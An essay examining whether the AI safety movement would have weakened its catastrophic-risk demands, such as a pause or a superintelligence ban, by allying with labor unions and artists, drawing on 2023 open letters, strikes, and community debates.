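# Would coalitions with labor and artists have diluted the AI safety movement's catastrophic-risk demands?

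## The alliance that was not made in 2023, and what dilution would mean

In 2023 two groups campaigned against the way companies were developing artificial intelligence, but they hardly worked together. One was the AI safety movement, a loose body of researchers, campaigners and funders concerned mainly with catastrophe from advanced AI, including human extinction. The other was made up of artists, writers, actors and their unions, who objected that AI companies had taken their work to train models and feared that employers would use those models to replace them.

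People in the safety movement still disagree about whether they should have sought an alliance with unions and artists. Critics of the idea worry about dilution, meaning that allies who wanted other things would have weakened the movement's catastrophic-risk demands. Those demands are intended to prevent mass death or the loss of human control over AI, and they include a pause in development and a ban on superintelligence (AI that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive work). Supporters argue that the movement was small and close to the industry, and that unions and artists could have given it numbers and legitimacy.

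### What the two groups asked for

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The institute counts 31,810 signatures.

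The letter mentions work twice. One of its opening questions is whether to "automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones", and it includes a request near the end for institutions to cope with economic and political disruption. Neither is a job-protection demand, meaning one intended to preserve people's work, pay or right to consent, such as a limit on replacing staff or a rule that companies need permission to train on an artist's pictures.

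In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, put the number of signatories at more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose companies were among those the March pause letter had asked to stop. The statement named no policy and required nothing of the company heads who signed it. A different organisation had written the pause letter, so the statement was not a retreat from it, but it is a reminder that allies other than unions can also weaken a text's demands.

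The demands of artists and unions were much more specific. When the screenwriters' strike began in May, the Writers Guild of America wanted a contract that barred AI from writing or rewriting scripts, being used as source material, or being trained on scripts the contract covered. The studios rejected this and offered annual meetings to discuss advances in technology, according to the WGA (2023). Actors went on strike in July. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, wanted informed consent and fair pay whenever a studio made a "digital replica" of a performer or changed a performance with AI (*An Important TV/Theatrical/Streaming Strike Update*). The union also claimed that the studios intended to scan background actors for half a day's pay and use their likenesses forever. The AMPTP, which bargains for the studios, denied this in *Statement From Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers Regarding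 False Claim* (2023), saying that any use beyond the original film would require the actor's consent and a negotiated payment.

More than 15,000 writers and supporters signed a July letter from the Authors Guild (2023) to the chief executives of OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta, Stability AI, IBM and Microsoft. They asked the companies to get permission before using copyrighted work, and to pay for past and continuing use and for the use of that work in a model's output. The same month Karla Ortiz, a concept artist on several Marvel films, put the illustrators' case to a Senate subcommittee. *Written Testimony of Karla Ortiz* (2023) says companies should train only on work whose owners have opted in, disclose their training data, and face suits for statutory damages in federal court if they train without consent.

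### Why an alliance looked possible, and why it looked unlikely

The two groups had some opponents in common. The Authors Guild wrote to companies whose AI work the Future of Life Institute wanted to pause, and Ortiz was suing three firms over image generators. The overlap was smaller for the striking unions, whose dispute was with film and television studios. Amazon and Apple were on the studios' side in the negotiations, but as television producers.

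Artists and the safety movement also shared an interest in slowing AI, at least in effect. Ortiz told senators that it is almost impossible to remove what a trained model has learned without destroying the model and starting from scratch. A strict opt-in rule applied to existing models would therefore have been a serious obstacle for their makers. But Ortiz was not trying to slow AI, and she said twice that she did not oppose the technology.

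The idea of slowing AI at all was fairly new to the AI safety community. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) wrote that the community had mostly dismissed it. The reasons she had heard included not wanting to seem to side with Luddism and wanting to stay friends with researchers at the AI companies. She replied that plenty of people outside the community also had a stake and could act. She wrote this in December 2022, the same month that others in the community were disputing whether to ally with artists.

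Some of the policies would have served both groups. A Lawfare article argues that rules aimed at immediate harms can make it easier to pass rules on more advanced AI, since lawmakers find it easier to amend a law than to write a new one. It also argues that screening models for present harms before release would give regulators a better chance of catching dangerous models.

However, artists and writers had a different idea of what AI was than the safety movement did. Ortiz called it "human intelligence, repackaged" and said that a generative model cannot create anything it has not already seen. The president of the Authors Guild said that AI "regurgitates what it takes in". The safety movement, by contrast, is afraid because it expects AI to outthink the people who built it. The two groups could have supported the same law for incompatible reasons, but they would have had trouble agreeing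 on a statement of why it was needed.

Mutual distrust was probably the greater obstacle. Days after the pause letter appeared, the researchers who wrote "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models, replied through the DAIR Institute (2023). They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking synthetic media, but called it fearmongering and hype. They blamed longtermism, a philosophy that gives great moral weight to the far future, for drawing attention away from exploited workers and from artists "seeing their work stolen for corporate profit". Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quotes one of them, Margaret Mitchell, as saying that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have", and notes that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the Future of Life Institute.

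The lists of signatories did not help the chances of an alliance. A report from The Verge, reproduced on the blog Joe.My.God., named Emad Mostaque among those who signed the pause letter. Mostaque ran Stability AI, one of the companies Ortiz was suing. After the extinction statement came out with three chief executives among its signatories, the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in a headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy.

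The critics at DAIR spoke about workers and artists without representing them, so their reply is weak evidence of what unions thought. An open letter to the British prime minister from October 2023, before the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, is better evidence. More than 100 organisations signed it, including the AFL-CIO, the American union federation, and its British counterpart, the TUC, helped coordinate it. In the passage quoted by UNI Global Union, an international union federation, the signatories describe the summit as a closed-door event too concerned with the "remote 'existential risks'" of systems whose makers now wanted to shape the rules. An alliance with safety campaigners would have had to confront the complaint about the summit's subject, but it might have helped address the complaint about who was included.

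### Three forms an alliance could have taken

"Alliance" can mean several arrangements, and the danger of dilution is not the same in each.

In parallel action, groups press the same target separately, each with its own demands. For example, the pause letter of March and the Authors Guild's letter of July both appealed to AI companies, although nobody seems to have coordinated them. Parallel action cannot weaken the wording of a demand, because no group has to change its text to suit another. But the groups may compete for coverage, and a legislator can still satisfy one and ignore the other.

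A single-issue coalition acts together on one bill or demand and on nothing else. The nearest example from 2023 included no union or artists' group. In October the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth organisation that campaigns on AI policy, published a joint letter, *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023). It backed a federal licensing system for AI similar to one that Senators Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed, with the strictest scrutiny for the most capable models. The two groups rejected what they called the "false choice" between documented harms and potentially catastrophic ones. Their letter made three policy requests, so it fits the definition only loosely, but it shows how partners can find a measure that serves both concerns and leave the rest aside. The risk is that they never take up a demand that only one of them cares about, such as a pause.

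In a joint platform, all the groups sign one list of everyone's demands. A later example is the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which the Future of Life Institute published in March 2026 on behalf of what it called a broad coalition. The declaration treats the replacement of human workers and the concentration of power as one problem. This form of alliance makes a catastrophic-risk demand most vulnerable to dilution, because the partners must agree on its wording, it is only one item on the list, and an opponent can grant the easier items instead.

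### What would count as dilution

The most direct test of dilution is whether the shared text keeps the specific terms of the catastrophic-risk demand. The pause proposed in March 2023 had a threshold (systems more powerful than GPT-4), a minimum length (six months) and a fallback (a government moratorium). A joint text that called only for "a pause on harmful AI" would have dropped all three.

A demand can also remain in a coalition's written platform but get little attention, so a second test is whether it keeps its share of press coverage, speeches and campaigners' time. That share can fall even as total attention to the demand grows. If a coalition with the unions had drawn five times the coverage, and a third of it had concerned extinction, the demand would have reached more people despite losing share. A falling share is dilution as defined here, but it does not by itself prove that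 the movement would have been worse off.

The remaining test is whether governments or companies enact a weaker version of the demand. The proper baseline is what the movement obtained without the alliance, which was not a pause. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits the movement's quiet work inside government and industry with real results, including Britain's institute for testing AI models and the transparency rules in President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which the Trump administration later rescinded. An alliance that produced only a modest law, far short of the March letter, could still have matched or beaten that record.

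Two other dangers are often called dilution but are distinct from it. One is capture, in which allies or supporters with a different goal take over a movement's direction. Transformer quotes the writer Anton Leicht, who expects a popular AI safety movement to be "captured by reductive overtones" and to end up supporting misguided proposals. Capture doesn't necessarily weaken a movement's demands, since a captured movement might make very strong ones, about data centres for instance, that do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

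Buy-off is a concession that satisfies one ally, who then leaves while the others' demand is unmet. The screenwriters' strike shows how this could have happened. It ended in September 2023 after 148 days, with what Coyle (2023) called significant guardrails against the use of AI. According to WGA East's *Summary of the 2023 WGA MBA*, the terms regulate AI on projects that the guild's contract covers. This was an ordinary settlement because the writers had no coalition partners to leave. If they had been in a coalition for a pause, they would have lost their most pressing reason to stay that month, even though the studios that made the concession had no power over how OpenAI trained its models. The wording of the pause demand would not have changed, but fewer people would have supported it.

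### The counterfactual problem

The closest evidence for how a 2023 alliance would have worked comes from the coalitions that safety groups built with unions and artists from 2024 on, but those coalitions worked under different conditions. AI systems had become far more capable, which made talk of losing control sound less remote to people outside the field. Public opinion had also shifted. Transformer cites surveys by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, in which the share of people who said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI rose from 62% in 2023 to 72% in the next round. The question measures support for regulation more than fear of catastrophe, and it covers only one country, but the rise suggests that an ally in 2023 would have been harder to persuade.

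The later coalitions are also a selected group, because their members found something they could agree on, and attempts that collapsed over the wording have mostly left no record. For both reasons, the later cases probably understate how much a 2023 alliance would have risked diluting the text of its demands. They may, however, overstate how much those demands would have been weakened on the way to becoming law. By the time of the later coalitions, the industry had organised against regulation, with a network of political action committees that, according to Transformer, started with more than $100 million. Part of the weakness of a later law may therefore be due to industry opposition, and a 2023 coalition would have faced less of that opposition.

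Five kinds of evidence bear on the question, and each has a different gap:

- Arguments from inside the safety community record what people at the time expected an alliance to cost or gain, but an expectation is not a result.
- A comparison of the demands can establish whether one law could have met both sets, though it cannot tell whether the groups would have agreed to write it.
- The history of earlier movements shows how often alliances of this type weakened a central demand, in cases that resemble AI only in part.
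- Surveys and message experiments can measure whether adding jobs or copyright to a message changes support for a catastrophic-risk demand, but respondents do not have to bargain with anyone.
- The record of the coalitions formed since 2024 is the only evidence in which real unions, artists and safety groups settled on a text and tried to get it enacted, and it carries the biases of timing and selection described above.

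## Arguments inside the safety community for and against broad alliances

People in the AI safety movement began to argue about allies in December 2022, three months before the pause letter. Most of the early argument took place on the website LessWrong, where much of the early writing on AI catastrophe appeared, and on the Effective Altruism Forum, which serves a movement that has supplied AI safety with a lot of its money and talent. Most of the writers spoke only for themselves, so their posts are good evidence of what people hoped for or feared from an alliance, but poor evidence of how many others agreed.

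The question arose because artists had just staged a mass protest against AI-generated images on ArtStation, a website where they display their work, and Grace had just published her essay on slowing down AI. Some artists were reportedly getting together to hire a lobbyist to press for stricter copyright law, and some people in the safety community were starting to think that artists could help slow AI down.

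### Barnett's case against helping the artists

Matthew Barnett's *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites* (2022) argued against allying with "neo-luddites", his term for people who wanted to restrict AI to protect workers' incomes. Barnett sympathised with artists who would lose money, but he thought that nearly free, personalised entertainment was worth more than their losses. He expected most LessWrong readers to agree, and he aimed his main argument at those who agreed but still wanted to work with the artists because the artists might slow AI down.

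He had little objection to a shallow alliance, in which safety campaigners told artists that they also wanted to delay AI, though for a different reason. He worried about campaigners who would help pass the artists' specific policies on the grounds that any delay was better than nothing.

Barnett's argument begins with the fact that AI progress has several inputs, mainly compute (the computing power used to train and run models), data and algorithms. A law that restricts one of these leaves developers free to advance through the others. It may also create an "overhang". If developers keep improving their chips and algorithms while a rule limits their data, they could make a sudden leap when the rule lapses. Barnett mentioned this danger but did not base his argument on it.

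He was more concerned that the artists would restrict the wrong input. He thought that restricting compute would lead to a different kind of advanced AI than restricting data, and that some kinds are easier to align, meaning easier to make pursue what people want. Safety campaigners should therefore choose restrictions for their effect on alignment. The artists had no reason to consider that effect, so their rules would help only by coincidence.

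Poor rules could also be hard to replace. Barnett thought that a country that had built its regulation around one approach would struggle to switch to a better one later. This seems to conflict with the Lawfare argument that amending an AI law is easier than writing a new one, but both could be true. Congress might easily add a requirement to an existing model-testing scheme but would have a harder time turning a copyright statute into a limit on compute.

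Finally, Barnett argued that a bad rule might make AI more dangerous, and he used copyright as the example. If Congress had let companies train commercial models only on very permissively licensed material, such as works in the public domain, in December 2022 they would have been limited mainly to material published before 1927, because copyright on older American works can last 95 years. Barnett suggested that talking to such a model might feel like talking to somebody from that period. He worried more about the effect on alignment research. An AI company could usually get the data it needed to make its models safer, unless the data was private. Under such a law it might not be able to, and nobody could know in advance which data would matter.

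*Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites* makes an important exception. If very powerful AI were less than five years away, Barnett wrote, it would be "desperate, but sensible" to join vaguely friendly groups and help them pass poorly designed rules. Five years from his post is December 2027, so somebody who expected very powerful AI before then could accept the rest of his argument and still favour an alliance. Barnett was somewhat more optimistic about the time left, and he expected other chances to regulate AI openly on the grounds that it could cause extinction. Five months later, prominent people endorsed that concern in the extinction statement, though without backing any regulation.

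### What the commenters disputed

Several commenters thought that Barnett had attacked a position nobody held. One, posting as scasper, said the argument counted against adopting the artists' whole agenda but not against working with them for specific purposes. Lauro Langosco similarly agreed that it would be bad for the safety movement to adopt whatever other groups proposed, but said that partners in a successful alliance would find their common interests and push for those. Davidmanheim objected that a general warning against allies gave people no criteria for judging an actual policy, and could lead them to shun colleagues who did policy work.

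Barnett partly conceded this. He admitted that he had been vague, said he was not asking anyone to refuse to collaborate with the people he called neo-luddites, and changed the title back to one that began with "Slightly". But he would not endorse funding the artists' lobbying group, and Davidmanheim, despite his other objections, agreed.

The commenter Jsevillamol assessed the policies that the artists' movement seemed likely to support. He thought requiring companies to label AI-generated content was slightly good for safety, and noted that people in the safety community had already called for this. He was undecided about removing copyright protection from AI-generated images, requiring artists to opt in before companies could train on their work, and pressing social media companies to show less AI-made content. He thought an opt-in rule would make training more difficult but could also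 create a market for large, well-curated datasets, which might help AI developers in the long run. Judging each policy separately seems more useful than a general verdict on artists as allies, and it allows the safety community to cooperate on labelling without endorsing anything else.

The copyright example proved weak. A commenter called c.trout, who expected Barnett to label them a neo-luddite, had not heard visual artists ask for an absolute ban on training with copyrighted work. The artists wanted companies to get consent, pay, or both, and c.trout knew of no proposal to stop companies from collecting the vast amount of non-artistic text online. The Authors Guild's letter of July 2023 later made demands of this kind. If companies could buy licences, their models would not be confined to material from the 1920s.

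Jsevillamol also doubted that copyright law would affect the data that alignment researchers need. He thought the useful data was material such as scores and direct feedback on a model's answers, which was unlikely to be public anyway. Quintin Pope disagreed because he believed that models acquire human values mainly by imitating what people have written. A narrower range of writers would therefore make the imitation less reliable and deny many people any influence on the values of the first transformative systems. Even if Pope was right, a data limit would also slow the development of more capable models. Scasper asked for a concrete story in which the law would hurt alignment researchers more than those making AI more powerful, and Barnett does not seem to have given one.

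Scasper also argued that restricting harmless models could slow dangerous ones. Strict copyright rules for image generators would reduce the revenue of companies that were also building riskier systems, and deter new companies from relying on the same source of income. They would slow research that might contribute to more general models, and could set legal precedents for other types of AI. This is plausible, but the size of the effect depends on how much of an AI company's money comes from the products that artists object to, and Scasper gave no figures. Chris_Leong objected that copyright rules might slow responsible projects in Western countries while less responsible ones continued elsewhere.

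Vanessa Kosoy tried to work out how strict a limit on data or compute should be. Kosoy compared the resources needed to build transformative AI in three ways:

- by brute force, using something like today's algorithms, which Kosoy expected to produce an unaligned system
- with better algorithms, but without any attempt at alignment
- with better algorithms and successful alignment.

An aligned system would probably need more resources than an unaligned one using the same better algorithms, but Kosoy guessed that brute force would need even more. Suppose, for illustration, that brute force needs 100 units, an aligned system 60 and an unaligned system with better algorithms 40. A cap of 80 would block brute force and still leave enough for an aligned system. A cap of 50 would be the worst choice, because developers could build an unaligned system but not an aligned one. A cap of 30 would block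 all three and provide more time, but a government that later raised it gradually would pass through the dangerous range between 40 and 60.

Kosoy thought most restrictions on data and compute might well do more good than harm, but considered the overall conclusion uncertain. The model does support Barnett on one point. A copyright law would set its limit according to who owns a work, so whether that limit fell at 80 or 50 would be a matter of luck.

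Another commenter, Dzoldzaya, rejected the assumption that the safety community could choose which rules a government adopted. At best, it might be one of several groups negotiating the rules, and it would have to compromise with the others. Dzoldzaya expected it to be a smaller interest group than the growing number of unemployed creative workers, though perhaps a better organised one, and thought that people who had lost their livelihood to AI would more readily believe that AI threatened everyone. If this is right, Barnett was comparing a bad law with an ideal one that the safety community could not have obtained.

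Barnett mainly feared that safety campaigners would spend their effort on a different demand, which might do nothing for safety or set it back. This is closer to capture than to dilution, since he did not expect artists to insist on softer wording in a demand for a pause. The outcome he feared depends on campaigners giving the artists much more than the limited cooperation that scasper and Langosco had in mind.

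### Whether allies would change what the movement believed

A subtler worry is that an alliance would change people's beliefs before it changed the text of their demands. In a later review of Grace's essay, one reader ranked it among the most important posts of 2022 but was uneasy about what had followed. In the reviewer's experience, the arguments that gained support for slowing AI were often about lost jobs, copyright, disinformation or damage to romantic relationships. The reviewer thought that anyone who accepted such arguments as reasons to stop AI should also oppose much other technology, including technology that had plainly benefited people. The reviewer considered allying with people who held these concerns "probably even a good call", but found it hard to be in an alliance without conflating one's own beliefs with those of one's allies.

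Others worried about self-censorship. One person feared that safety researchers in a large coalition would avoid saying things that seemed weird to their allies in AI ethics, which studies AI's present harms, such as bias and exploitation. Another replied that this was probably a real drawback, but that allies also bring knowledge the movement lacks, so the net effect on its thinking could be good.

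This matters for 2023 because the safety movement's main claims already sounded weird to many people. If spokespeople had gradually stopped mentioning extinction to keep a coalition comfortable, the movement could have kept its catastrophic-risk demand in writing but no longer explained the reason for it. A legislator would then have had no reason to prefer a pause to a less demanding measure. Nobody in these discussions measured how often allies have this effect, and the reviewer relied on personal observation. The people the reviewer described had adopted their allies' arguments as rhetoric, which they could have done without a formal alliance.

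### The case for a common front

The safety movement already had close ties to the AI companies, so it was not choosing between alliance and independence. Grace discussed the belief that pushing for slower progress would be "defecting" against friends who worked on AI, and she thought the word was unfair. AI researchers might punish a campaign for caution, but that would not make the campaign a betrayal. If anything deserved condemnation, in her view, it was building machines that might destroy the world or standing by while others did.

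Gideon Futerman took this further shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. He argued that the AI safety and AI ethics camps had the same political problem even though they disagreed about what AI was. A few unaccountable companies were either overselling crude imitators of text and causing harm, or building models close to superintelligence and risking everyone's lives. Either way, he argued, the remedy was to slow or stop the companies' most dangerous research, reduce the hype and bring in public scrutiny.

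Futerman wanted a broad coalition to combine methods including controls on compute, competition law, liability for harmful outputs and support for copyright lawsuits. He had worked on solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, and said that much smaller coalitions had halted that technology for at least a decade. He admitted that forming alliances might sometimes feel like losing sight of the goal, but he expected a broader coalition to strengthen the demands.

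Futerman's argument is persuasive about the common opponent but less so about the remedy. Two groups can blame the same company but want different things from it, and the company may be able to satisfy one of them with small concessions. Futerman was also writing mainly about AI ethics researchers, and his account of a common opponent fits the striking film and television unions less well.

Remmelt Ellen made a more practical proposal later in 2023, during the Effective Altruism Forum's week of debate about a pause. He had drafted a plan to persuade a funder to support creative workers' lawsuits against AI companies that trained on their work without permission. American creators had already filed six class actions. Ellen knew of none in the European Union, where he thought the legal case was stronger. If the approach worked, it would become a template for suits over working conditions, unsafe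 products and pollution.

Ellen preferred lawsuits to new legislation partly because creators could begin enforcing existing laws at once, whereas a new law might take years and industry lobbyists would try to weaken it. A court would also ask whether a company had caused specific damage, so creators and safety advocates did not need to agree about the future of AI. This is a considerable advantage for avoiding dilution. Under Ellen's plan, the two groups would act in parallel, with one paying some of the other's costs.

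A commenter defended the plan with an analogy to an environmental group that wants to stop a new coal power plant because of its carbon emissions. Neighbours also oppose the plant, but only because it will spoil their view, and they have noticed that the developer never got proper planning permission. Moving the plant elsewhere would satisfy the neighbours but not the environmentalists. The commenter thought the environmentalists would still be foolish to refuse to help, because the neighbours' protests and lawsuits would delay the developer and add to its expenses, other sites are hard to find, and the developer might abandon the project. The neighbours would also do most of the work, and some might come to care about emissions.

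The analogy works best if AI companies have no other way to get training data. A coal developer needs a particular type of land, but an AI company that loses a copyright case may be able to buy licences. Another Forum member later pointed out that large AI companies were already negotiating with major copyright holders, and that some of those holders were building their own AI divisions. If companies can buy licences, the lawsuits would raise the cost of training without stopping it. That may still be useful, just as a delay would help the coal plant's opponents, but it would be much less than a pause.

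Other Forum members objected to Ellen's plan for different reasons. One said nuisance lawsuits would alienate sympathetic people inside the AI companies, whom the movement needed to turn public pressure into useful action. Ellen answered that years of good relations with the companies had only helped them scale up. The critic agreed that the old approach had focused too much on insiders, but wanted to combine it with Ellen's. Another member supported the existing lawsuits but doubted that any would finish within 6 to 12 months, and thought extra money should go to a campaign for a global pause. A third pointed out that a lost case can set a harmful precedent, and Ellen agreed that this was a strong point.

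Ellen continued to recommend this kind of support. *Remmelt's Quick takes* (Remmelt, 2024) listed places to donate in order to restrict AI companies. The list included PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development; the Concept Art Association, which Davidmanheim had thought it ineffective to fund; and the DAIR Institute, whose researchers had denounced the pause letter. Another Forum post, *What are ways to prevent development of dangerous AI?*, proposes funding creators' lawsuits and providing media support for unions negotiating contracts under which workers are not forced to use AI. The creators and unions would not need to hold any view about extinction to receive this support.

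### Leicht's case against a popular movement

By 2025 the argument had widened from artists to the general public. Safety organisations were trying to turn public concern about AI into an organised constituency, and in September Leicht argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that this would do more harm than good. He expected that a movement could not grow on arguments about loss of control alone and would also have to draw on fear of unemployment, environmental concerns and hostility to technology companies.

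Leicht's first argument was that safety policy changes too quickly for a mass movement. People join a movement for its specific demands and may see any change to them as a betrayal. But which AI safety measures are useful depends on changing technical and political facts, such as how competitive Chinese models are and whether companies gain more from training a model or from giving it more computing power when it runs. Leicht said that a movement built around a pause at GPT-4's level, or around a fixed threshold of training compute, would have been basically unworkable by the time he wrote.

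A 2023 coalition that had recruited union members behind the pause letter's GPT-4 threshold would soon have had to explain why the threshold needed to change. The problem is much smaller for a demand that does not refer to a particular model. Leicht contrasted AI safety with the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different motives behind a single policy, and said that AI safety had no equally ambitious policy goal. A ban on superintelligence would seem to be that ambitious, although lawyers and engineers would still have to agree on a definition and revise it over time.

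Leicht also thought that supporters would have no way to see progress. Road safety campaigners could count deaths, which let them move from seat belts to car design to speed limits without losing their purpose. There is no similar count for the risk of extinction. Some apparent victories might even be harmful, for instance if companies stopped releasing their most advanced models and used them only internally. Leicht did not discuss the imbalance this could have created in a coalition with unions. A union can show its members a contract, while the safety groups would have had little to show for the same months of work, so it would have been natural for the coalition to spend more of its time on demands that produced results.

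His third claim was that more popular causes would capture the movement. Hostility to corporations and concerns about bias and inequality are close to the safety agenda and easier to explain. If the movement's leaders could not convincingly explain what supporters should ask for, supporters would take up those causes instead, particularly in the run-up to the 2028 presidential election, which he expected to be populist.

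Leicht argued that when a safety organisation points to a movement, it is telling politicians that adopting its proposal will win them votes. The more loosely the proposal is connected to what the movement's members want, the less convincing this is. Politicians can then answer a general demand for AI regulation with a law that sounds responsive but does little about catastrophe. The safety demand could be diluted in this way at enactment even if the coalition's own text kept every detail of it. For a 2023 alliance, this is probably the most worrying part of his argument, because the unions' and artists' demands were much more specific than those in the extinction statement.

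Finally, Leicht feared that organised support would look fake. Earlier in 2025, 99 senators had voted to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. He thought they did so partly because they believed the public opposition, which the political strategist Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn had helped to express, was genuine. If safety funders had built that opposition, the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed it. He said that senior officials in the Trump administration were already watching where safety money went. Politicians care about a few thousand committed activists mainly as a sign of what many other voters think, and activists recruited by a funder are a much weaker sign.

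This last objection is weaker when the allies already exist. The Writers Guild and SAG-AFTRA had their own members and grievances in 2023, and no one could have claimed that the AI safety movement had invented them. The objection is stronger against Ellen's plan to fund artists' lawsuits with safety money. An AI company could have tried to present the artists as fronts for people with other aims, even if the artists' legal claims were sound.

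Leicht recommended narrow organisations, each of which could speak credibly for one group, and suggested labour and artists' copyright as possible subjects. His model was Encode, the youth organisation that had backed AI licensing in 2023 and later made progress with legislation on child sexual abuse material. Groups like this would be harder to capture, and a controversy at one would do less damage to other safety organisations.

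Leicht thought the narrow groups would benefit from not being identified by outsiders as primarily concerned with safety. But if safety funders set up or paid for such groups, critics could make the accusation of fake support that he wanted to avoid. His advice seems safest when a group would exist without safety money and openly says where its interests overlap with those of its partners.

### Too weak to steer, or too weak to win alone

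In an Effective Altruism Forum thread on criticisms of PauseAI, one critic said that many of the group's members were trying to unite everyone who opposed AI, including environmentalists and copyright lobbyists. The critic expected the coalition to end up working on things like image generators, which have little to do with extinction, and said it might even strengthen the largest companies by depriving independent researchers of open datasets.

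Another member replied that this fear assumes the allies have much more influence than the safety groups. If the safety groups are too weak to steer a coalition, they may also be too weak to win against the AI industry alone. They might then do better in a coalition that only slowed AI in general than alone with a precise demand they had no chance of achieving. The member did not claim to know whether this was true, and suggested seriously trying to build a coalition before giving up on the idea.

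The reply is a good one, but it assumes that general slowing does some good, which Barnett and the critic both questioned. It also treats influence as a single quantity, when a small group of respected experts might have little power over a crowd of protesters and still persuade a minister to set up a testing institute. Leicht believed that expert credibility was one of the movement's two main assets, and that a badly run popular movement could damage it. So the weakness of safety groups within a coalition does not prove that they were equally weak outside one, at least for modest measures. The reply is more convincing for a pause, which the movement had failed to get by either route.

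A comment in the same thread gave a small sign that allies might agree to more than the critic expected. The commenter had met the leader of Australia's voice actors' association and reported that they agreed on many topics, including the need for a government AI safety institute. But this was one conversation, and an institute is much easier to support than a pause.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) makes the case for a broader base. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network and describes extinction as his main concern, said that campaigners had to "take side roads to get to the destination". He wanted them to approach parents worried about their children, people living near planned data centres and anyone else with a complaint about AI. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, argued that the industry would always have more money and political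 influence than the AI safety movement on its own. He expected Congress to act on AI in some way, and organised constituencies to decide what the law contained.

Leicht expected that a movement devoted to everybody's concerns would push extinction out of the eventual law. But McCoy argued that the safety community's concerns would also be left out if it stayed out of politics. Transformer concedes that traditional advocates might have to give up some control of their message. It also reports that Leicht recognised a large gap in understanding between insiders and everyone else but had no solution to it.

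Sherman's career shows that Leicht's worry about reputation had some basis. The Center for AI Safety hired him to lead its public engagement and parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. Sherman said he regretted the language. But his main concern was extinction, and no union or artists' group was involved, so the movement can embarrass its experts even without such allies. Research on whether radical groups help or harm moderate ones is better evidence than a single case.

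Campaigns against data centres are a more recent version of the coal-plant analogy. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that more than 800 community groups in 49 American states were organising against data centre projects in 2026. They had stalled over $156 billion of planned construction in 2025, and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. They objected mostly over water, electricity bills and who would profit. The post concludes that allies can be strategically useful without sharing the movement's way of thinking. People with local concerns can clearly obstruct AI infrastructure on a large scale, but it is less clear that this reduces the risk of catastrophe, because a company may build the same data centre somewhere else.

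### Agreement on superintelligence and nothing else

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggest in "Keep the Coalition Large" that people can unite against superintelligence while the coalition stays neutral on other disputes, such as whether AI art is acceptable. An illustrator who hates image generators and a programmer who enjoys them could both belong without settling their disagreement.

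A strictly single-issue coalition would avoid several of the problems described above. Safety campaigners would not have to support Barnett's hypothetical copyright law or pretend to share the artists' reasons for wanting it. The central demand would stay the same from year to year, which partly answers Leicht's point about changing policies. Because the members would have agreed on nothing else, that demand could not lose priority to others, as it could under Sherman's plan to take up everybody's complaints. Some later campaigners have tried to unite people with varied motives behind the slightly looser demand to slow down. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* describes one such attempt, a march in London.

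Neutrality, however, makes artists harder to recruit. They may find nothing objectionable in a neutral campaign, but it doesn't advance anything they were already fighting for. Individuals who fear superintelligence for their own reasons may accept that, but an organisation would have been harder to persuade in 2023. The Writers Guild was on strike over who would write scripts, and its leaders would have had to explain to members without pay why the union was spending time on a campaign that took no position on that question.

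## Whether job protection and safety demands conflict

Few of the demands made by unions and artists would have contradicted a catastrophic-risk demand. A government could make AI companies pay writers, forbid employers to fire people by algorithm, and halt the training of larger models. But it could also do only the first two, and many coalition members would then have what they wanted. The one outright conflict is over construction, and it has grown since 2023. A halt to building data centers would slow AI development, and some unions support one, but members of other unions earn much of their living by building them.

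### Eight demands compared

The table below compares how eight demands would affect frontier training, the training of the most capable general-purpose models. The entries are judgements based on what each demand would require, because governments have hardly tried most of them. A group accepts a demand as a full settlement if it would stop campaigning after winning only that demand.

| Demand | Effect on frontier training | How it could raise the risk | Who might accept it as a full settlement |
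|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in rule for training data | Slows it if many owners refuse; otherwise adds a cost | Developers may rely more on other inputs, with unknown effects on safety | Many artists and writers |
| Pay for creators | Adds a cost | Creators gain an income that depends on AI companies | Creators who mainly want money; large copyright holders |
| Limits on replacing staff | None directly, though lower sales may leave companies less to invest | Little | Unions whose contracts contain the limits |
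| Human decisions on hiring and firing | None | Little | Hardly anyone, since unions want it along with other protections |
| Income support | None | Public resistance to faster development may weaken | Workers who fear poverty more than losing their occupation |
| Data-center moratorium | Slows the growth of compute, but existing sites keep running | Construction may move abroad, or surge when the moratorium ends | Some residents near planned sites |
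| Limit on training compute | Slows or stops it directly | Developers may make a sudden leap if the limit lapses | Some safety campaigners; few artists or unions |
| Ban on superintelligence | Stops it wherever the law draws the line | Developers may work in secret or exploit a poor definition | Many safety campaigners; few artists or unions |

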